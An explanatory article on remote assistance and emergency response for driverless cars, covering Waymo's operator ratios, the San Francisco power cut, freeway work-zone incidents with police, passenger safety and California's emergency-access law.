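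A network delay of a quarter of a second hardly matters for a stopped car waiting for advice, and the remote operator takes far longer than that to respond. If she needs 30 seconds to understand the scene and answer, a car that kept moving at 70 mph would travel 939 metres in that time.

The senator had asked in his letter about the longer delay, both from the car's request until a person begins to deal with it and from that person's response until the car acts. The figures he got are mostly for the network alone. Companies do measure the rest. Motional, for example, assesses its agents partly on how long they take to connect and resolve a request, but it didn't give the times in its letter.

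Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that he would soon introduce a bill with standards for latency, staff location, qualifications and reporting. A latency limit would be most useful for remote driving, but it would probably have made no difference in Austin, where the bus's stop arms were still out when the car drove past.

### Seventy people for three thousand cars

Waymo reported in February 2026 that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars. Agents only take calls, so none of them watches 43 cars at once.

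These figures put a loose upper limit on how often Waymo's cars request help, which the company won't disclose. If each call takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can handle at most 8,400 calls an hour. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles each hour on average, so the agents can keep up with at most about one request every 2.8 miles. The true rate is presumably much lower, since agents need some idle time to answer promptly.

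The fleet has probably grown since then. A recall in June 2026 covered 3,871 Waymo units, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). With the same 70 agents, that would be about 55 cars each, but Waymo may have hired more agents.

The average ratio of cars to agents is a poor guide to how long cars wait when many need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars ask for help at the same moment and each call takes 30 seconds. The 70 agents need just over seven minutes to answer them all, and the average car waits about half that time, which is tolerable in a car park but not in the middle of a junction.

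Waits get longer if the calls keep coming. Seventy agents can answer 140 calls a minute. If 200 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after half an hour 1,800 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue then will wait nearly 13 minutes. If the calls also take twice as long, because the scenes are confusing or the video is poor, the agents can answer only 70 a minute and the queue grows by 130 a minute.

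### The San Francisco power cut

Something like this happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo eventually paused its service and sent the cars back to their depots in waves.

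San Francisco's county transport authority, SFCTA, gives a harsher account. It reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. It declined to give city supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had published its worldwide totals two weeks earlier. It also wouldn't say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic.

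The simple surge calculation doesn't explain a jam on that scale. If 1,500 cars had each sent one request that took 30 seconds to answer, 70 agents would have cleared the queue in under 11 minutes. Either cars sent repeated requests, or the requests took much longer to answer, or far fewer agents were free. The power outage may also have degraded mobile networks, which would have slowed the video. And a car that gets an answer still can't move if another car is stuck in front of it. A comment from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society cited pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if each agent handles one car at a time.

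The agents may therefore have had a good view of each junction but not of the overall pattern of stalled cars, which was the information that mattered. The cars were requesting confirmation about thousands of dark signals that had one common cause, and a single message to them about the power cut could have answered many of those requests at once. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when its service was small. It is now giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

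That should reduce the number of calls in the next power cut, but it also removes a human check. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the agents caught mistakes, and Waymo's account doesn't include that figure.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He has argued that companies need a way to bring in extra remote staff quickly during a power cut or an earthquake. The more readily the cars ask for help out of caution, the bigger the surge in requests will be. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, took the jam as evidence that remote assistance needs regulation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

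### Is the car or the person responsible?

The companies say the car remains the driver. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, wrote to Markey that its system acts on a suggestion only when it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Zoox told him that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo's system can also reject advice. Motional reported that its remote assistance had never played a part in a crash or near miss.

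There is a good argument for this. The car has sensors all round and no network delay, so its view is current when it moves. If a cyclist rides into a route that a remote assistant has approved, the car should brake anyway. The assistant, watching slightly delayed video, would be a worse judge of whether to brake.

Koopman replies that a remote assistant shares in the driving because her answer can cause a crash. His main example is a Waymo car in San Francisco whose remote assistant told it that a traffic light was green when it was red. The car entered the junction, and a mishap followed involving a crossing vehicle that had a green light. Nobody was seriously hurt. Koopman observes that we would normally call a person who decides to enter a junction on red the driver, and blame her for the result.

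In both the San Francisco and Austin cases, the car requested help because it was uncertain what a light showed, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. This weakens the companies' assurance. The ability to refuse advice is strong protection against collisions with things the car can detect, such as a cyclist in its path, but weak protection against mistakes about signals and rules. Markey's office is right to cite the Austin case as a reason to doubt the companies' claim on this point.

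Koopman probably goes too far when he suggests, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, that a Waymo car arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it gets help. A Level 2 driver has to watch throughout and can brake at any moment, whereas a remote assistant answers a question and may not see what happens next. Calling the assistant a Level 2 driver would give her a duty she can't carry out. Koopman himself describes a spectrum of roles, and he doesn't want crashes blamed on remote workers whom a company can easily replace.

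Whether a remote assistant counts as a driver matters for licences and lawsuits, but much less for deciding how carefully to design the job. Rudin and colleagues accept the industry's definition, in which the assistant never drives, but they still recommend that companies develop, test and operate remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it introduces no safety risks. That is the sensible default because companies can follow it without settling who the driver is.

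### What should the operations centre show?

Most of Rudin and colleagues' recommendations for displays follow from the assistant's late arrival at the scene. The main information should fit in one window so that she doesn't have to search for it. The display should show clearly what the problem is and suggest the relevant procedure, as airliner displays do when something fails. It should also show when the car is ready for guidance, whether it is following her guidance, and whether it has found that it can't do so safely. Otherwise, she can't tell whether the car has rejected her guidance or is still waiting for it.

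They would also like cars to call for help earlier when possible. If the software predicts that it will need help, it could alert an assistant while the car is still moving, or slow the car gradually instead of stopping abruptly in a motorway lane. This would give the assistant more time to understand the scene, but it would also produce more false alarms, each occupying an assistant whom another car might need.

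There is little research on remote assistants themselves. Rudin and colleagues describe a study by Schrank and colleagues of a workplace with seven screens. Three show live video from the car, and the others show the car's technical state, incoming requests, a map, and a close-up on which the assistant can draw a route. A second task made people slower, and their situation awareness fell as their mental load rose, even in routine, well-practised work. Schrank and colleagues advised starting assistants on a few kinds of task and adding more gradually.

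This suggests that an assistant can have too many screens as well as too few. Seven screens may suit someone planning a route through a blocked street, but someone checking whether a bus's lights are flashing needs one sharp video of the bus.

Too little work is also a risk for remote operators, as it is for drivers who supervise. Companies handle this very differently. According to their letters, May Mobility's assistants work shifts of under eight hours with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. Neither company gives error rates, so the effect of this difference is unknown.

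Rudin and colleagues want assistants to learn the streets they cover and the software's weaknesses, and to pass a certification test like the one for US airline dispatchers. They also recommend simulations of real cases that assistants found difficult. May Mobility already builds simulations from sessions that an assistant could have handled better and discusses each session with her individually, which gives her the feedback that Bainbridge considered essential.

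The MITRE report proposes measures for judging an operations centre, including how long stopped cars wait for a response and how many collisions involve remote assistance, but not the share of remote assistants' answers that were wrong. The Austin case involved no collision, so a count of collisions would miss it. Companies could measure the error rate by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into an assistant's ordinary calls, as long as no real car is waiting on the result. They could then test whether a second camera, a replay or a better question reduces errors.

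## What do police, firefighters and passengers need to know about a driverless car?

Unlike a remote assistant, police officers and firefighters are at the scene but have no display. They most need to know whether the car will stay where it is and how to make it stay there. A passenger may see exactly what the car is doing wrong but have no way to correct it.

### Five things to find out quickly

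A police officer directing traffic around an ordinary car gets most of his information from the driver. He holds up a hand and sees whether she looks at him and stops. If she seems confused, he can shout or walk over to her window. None of this works when the driver's seat is empty. The officer has probably not been trained on this particular car either, and he can't reach the pedals, if it has any, because the door is locked.

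He needs to find out:

- whether the car is driving itself
- whether it has detected him and recognised his signals
- what it will do next
- how to stop it or move it
- whom to call.

The car's next move is often the hardest thing to judge. A driverless car that has stopped near a fire engine may have reached a minimal risk condition and be staying there, or it may be waiting for a remote assistant's answer and about to drive over the hose. Someone on the pavement can't tell which. Even a specialist who has spent four years pressing for a stricter definition of the minimal risk condition admitted, in a commentary for Stanford CIS, to not knowing what Waymo's system does while it waits for remote help.

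### Two days on Bay Area freeways

Waymo began driving on California's freeways in November 2025. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reported that the company paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into roadworks, and resumed them in July. A recall notice issued during the pause listed six incidents in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that the software had sometimes failed to recognise the roadworks and sometimes given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

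On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered an active work zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another met a "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while people clear the road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated, and an officer swerved into the gap (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*). The Waymo then stayed behind with the other traffic. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes workers standing on the freeway ahead.

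On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this legal term as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the state waits until it has finished investigating. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market the same day but continued testing with specialists at the wheel. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

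Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. It had finished the software update for the junctions but was still working on the one for freeways, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488. It also reports that the freeway filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, so the problem continued after the traffic break. Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury.

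### Could the officers reach Waymo?

The Highway Patrol said it had not communicated with Waymo about the traffic break, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, which relayed a report by NBC Bay Area. Potter adds that there was no contact before or after the break. Neither account describes officers trying and failing to call the company, so the incident isn't evidence that Waymo was unreachable.

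The officers also had a good reason not to call. Since July 2026, state law has required companies to answer their emergency line within 30 seconds, but a car at 65 mph covers nearly 900 metres in that time. An officer would then have to explain which car he meant, probably while driving. Blocking the gap with a patrol car was faster, and it worked.

Officers did reach Waymo in two earlier cases, both in 2025. Police in San Bruno pulled over an empty Waymo for an illegal U-turn and contacted the company to report the "glitch", according to Hoodline (2025). After a fire beside Interstate 280, a Highway Patrol officer phoned Waymo's dispatch, which authorised him to drive the car. The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025) reported that he drove it the wrong way off the freeway and parked it. Both cars had already stopped, so the officers had time to call.

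### The car's failure and the officers'

On Interstate 280, the car apparently did not recognise that patrol cars weaving across the lanes meant "stay behind us". Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context" (WPXI, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026). Giving the officers more information would not have corrected the car's mistake. On US 101, the cars entered a closed work zone, which they should have recognised without an officer's help.

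The officers, meanwhile, couldn't tell whether the car had recognised the traffic break, and they had no quick way to command it except by getting in front of it. The Highway Patrol said the car "ultimately complied", but a car that brakes for a patrol car across its path may only be avoiding a collision. If so, it may try to get past again when another gap opens, whereas a car that had recognised the traffic break would stay back.

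Still, the officers mainly lacked control of the car. If they had known that the car would head for the gap, they would presumably have blocked it in much the same way, perhaps a second or two earlier.

A crash on 8 May 2026 is a better example of missing information. AutoSpies, citing Waymo's recall filing, reports that officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction and one of them waved a Waymo to a stop. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car rolled forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

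When the car stopped, the officer had good reason to expect it to stay stopped, because a human driver who briefly loses sight of an officer still remembers being told to wait. He couldn't have known that this car's software would stop acting on his signal once he was out of view. If he had known, he might have stood somewhere else or asked a colleague to block the lane.

A light on the car that meant "waiting for the officer" probably wouldn't have helped, because it would have gone out just as traffic came between them, when the officer couldn't see the car anyway. The problem had to be fixed in the software. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November, the day of the traffic break, but that update was for junctions, so it may not have been meant to cover weaving patrol cars.

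### Passengers who can see but not steer

The California DMV defines a passenger as someone with no role in operating the vehicle, who may enter a destination but doesn't monitor the driving. Elliot Slade ended up monitoring it in May 2026, when the Waymo taking him and his fiancée from San Mateo to San Francisco drove through the cones into a freeway work zone and sped up. A patrol car chased it. In an ABC7 interview relayed by Attack of the Fanboy's *San Francisco man says he feared for his life*, Slade recalled officers shouting "Stop Waymo". The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential area.

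Slade had noticed the signs, lights, cones and police, and he understood what they meant. By Endsley's measure, he had better situation awareness than many drivers in takeover experiments. He thought he was going to die, and a display of the planned path might have helped by showing him whether the car was about to leave the work zone, but it would not have let him change the path.

Passengers in Waymo's cars can press a button to request that the car pull over, and the software chooses where. That's reasonable on an ordinary street, but in a work zone, passengers can't be sure whether the car will stop among the workers or keep driving until it finds a place it rates as safe.

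A voice link to a remote agent might do more. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires driverless passenger cars to have one for failures and other dangerous conditions. The passenger has to be able to open the link himself, because software that hasn't recognised a work zone won't call for help with it. He can also tell the agent what the car has missed, such as "we're in a closed lane and the police are behind us". In a chase, officers may reach the company fastest through him, if he thinks to use the link and someone answers.

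Passengers can also be the reason for an emergency call. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) opens with Ditto Kasendar, who was riding home in a robotaxi and next remembers Los Angeles firefighters opening the door to ask if he was OK. A taxi driver would have spoken to him or shaken his shoulder. A remote agent can speak to a rider, but if he doesn't reply, the agent can't tell from his silence whether he is asleep or unconscious, and some companies' agents can't see inside the cabin.

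Waymo provides over half a million trips a week. If one rider in 10,000 didn't respond at the end of the trip, that would be about 50 a week. If one in 50 of those was really ill, firefighters would be sent to 49 sleeping riders for each emergency. A view of the cabin could probably reduce the number of unnecessary visits, but riders would have less privacy. It also would not always distinguish sleep from an overdose, so someone would still have to go and check.

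### California's emergency line

California's law on emergencies involving driverless cars took effect on 1 July 2026. Phil Ting, the state legislator behind it, described it as a response to incidents in San Francisco, where the cars had impeded fire engines and driven into crime scenes, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. The law requires a company to have a free telephone line for emergency officials and a two-way voice device in each car, according to the text published by FindLaw. The person who answers a call must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make the car move as the official directs.

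The law also sets time limits, which cover less than they seem to.

| What the company must do | Time limit | What the limit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the telephone line | 30 seconds | Identifying the car and stopping it |
| Answer a request through the car's voice device | 30 seconds | Reaching the car and finding the device |
| Direct its cars to leave or avoid an emergency area | 2 minutes | The time the cars take to get out |
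| Give an agency what it needs to send such directions | 30 business days | Any emergency before then |

The telephone line is useful when a stopped car is in a fire engine's way, but it is little help when the car is moving. The voice device could be quicker for an officer beside the car, because the agent already knows which car the officer is calling about.

The statute requires the person answering the telephone to have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads". It doesn't define the phrase, and nobody can have such awareness, in Endsley's sense, of a fleet of thousands. California DMV's version is more realistic because it requires awareness only of "the autonomous vehicle". An agent could meet it by opening the car's cameras when the call comes in, but 30 seconds is little time to take in a fire scene before she has to give an answer.

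The officer who drove the Waymo away from the fire shows that the arrangement can work, but that was only one car, before the 30-second rule. A citywide emergency would be harder to handle. In another power cut like San Francisco's, officers would be calling about stalled cars while the cars were sending their own requests for help. In 2024, a federal advisory committee quoted by Stanford CIS recommended "break-the-glass plans" for emergencies. Companies would need such a plan to keep answering within 30 seconds.

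### Telling the whole fleet to keep out

An official can also send a company an "emergency geofencing message", which names an area that its cars must leave or avoid. A company whose cars do not comply may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the California DMV's April 2026 announcement of the rules.

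Unlike a phone call about a single car, this remedy lets one message cover cars that haven't arrived yet. Three Waymo cars entered the work zone on US 101. A message after the first one entered might have kept the other two out if they came several minutes apart, but not if they all came together.

The law doesn't fit roadworks well, however, because it defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" and construction crews plan their closures. An officer could reasonably declare an emergency once a car is driving among the workers, but a message would be more useful before that happens. For planned closures, it would be better to send cars the information in advance. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said that agencies were already working to feed details of construction projects into data exchanges that connect to vehicles, according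 to Attack of the Fanboy. That depends on crews reporting when and where they actually put out the cones, which may not match the plan.

### What a light on the outside can show

The California DMV requires a driverless car to have an indicator inside the cabin that shows when the automation is on. This helps a passenger, or an officer who has already opened the door. With a lamp on the outside, people in the street could also see when the automation is on. Mercedes-Benz announced in 2023 that California and Nevada had approved turquoise outside lamps for its Level 3 cars.

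Such a lamp is most useful in Level 3 cars, because an officer who sees a woman reading at the wheel can't otherwise tell whether she is using the car as its makers intended or endangering others. The state's rules require manufacturers of Level 3 cars to publish a description of whatever display or indicator shows automated mode, and to give that description to emergency services where the cars operate.

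An officer can usually tell that a robotaxi is driving itself because the driver's seat is empty. An outside lamp showing whether the car is in autonomous mode would be more useful when someone is in that seat. The Almanac reported that the Highway Patrol had clarified that a Waymo "was never in autonomous mode" while an officer drove it the wrong way along Interstate 280. Other drivers could have seen this from an outside lamp.

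But a mode lamp shows only that the automation is on. It would have stayed lit while the Waymo was heading for the gap in the traffic break. A lamp showing that the car was going to stay stopped would be more useful to a firefighter, provided it was reliable. The firefighter would rely on it when laying a hose in front of the car, so a false signal would be worse than no lamp.

US regulators have allowed driverless lorries to use warning beacons mounted on the cab when they stop on a motorway shoulder, instead of the warning triangles a human driver would put out. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) quotes Todd Spencer, president of an association of independent truckers, who objected to "relaxing safety standards" for the industry. The beacon warns approaching traffic that a lorry has stopped, but an officer walking up to the cab still needs to know whether the lorry might pull away.

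### Guides, training and taking the wheel

Companies must give emergency services a plan for dealing with their cars and, under the April 2026 rules, update it every year. A guide can cover all five of the officer's questions, but he can't read it while the car is coming towards him, just as a driver can't read the owner's manual while driving. Several companies may also operate in one city, each with its own guide. A dispatcher with the guides on her screen could look up the right page and read it to him over the radio, which would probably work better than relying on him to remember the training.

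According to FindLaw's text of the law, police and firefighters are entitled to use a car's override system in an emergency if it has one that lets a person on the spot move it, and the company must train them. Manual control is the only remedy that is familiar to officers, and with the automation off they no longer have to work out what the software will do. But it works only if the car is stationary, has a steering wheel and the officer can get into it. The law exempts most commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from the rules on override access and in-car voice devices, although the state may write separate rules for them.

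California also now lets police send a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks traffic law. Officers in San Bruno had issued no citation because there was no driver to receive one, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn* (2025). Critics told Hoodline the notices fall short of real citations because they carry no fine. The notices may still push companies to fix their software, but they come too late to help an officer in the path of a moving car.

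### Would people misuse a stop control?

A large button on the outside that stops the car would be the simplest remedy, but anyone could press it. ABC7 News mentions a video of people climbing on stalled Waymos in San Francisco, and some of them would probably press such a button for fun. A robber could use it to trap a passenger. Hogan points out that hand signals raise the same problem, because the person waving a car through a red light may not be a police officer.

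California gives officials access to the car through a remote person, who can check the scene on the cameras before letting anyone take the wheel. This is sensible when the request is to move the car, since a thief could ask for the same thing. It makes less sense when the request is only to keep a stopped car where it is. Checking takes time, and keeping the car stopped needlessly usually does less harm than letting it drive into a fire scene.

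One compromise is an outside control that works only when the car is already stationary and holds it there until a remote agent releases it. A firefighter could press the button, lay a hose and fight the fire. A prankster could use it to strand a car, but pranksters can already do that by standing in front of one. If someone was threatening the passenger, the agent could check the cameras and release the car. The control would not have helped on Interstate 280, where the car was moving and the officers would still have needed a patrol car in the gap.
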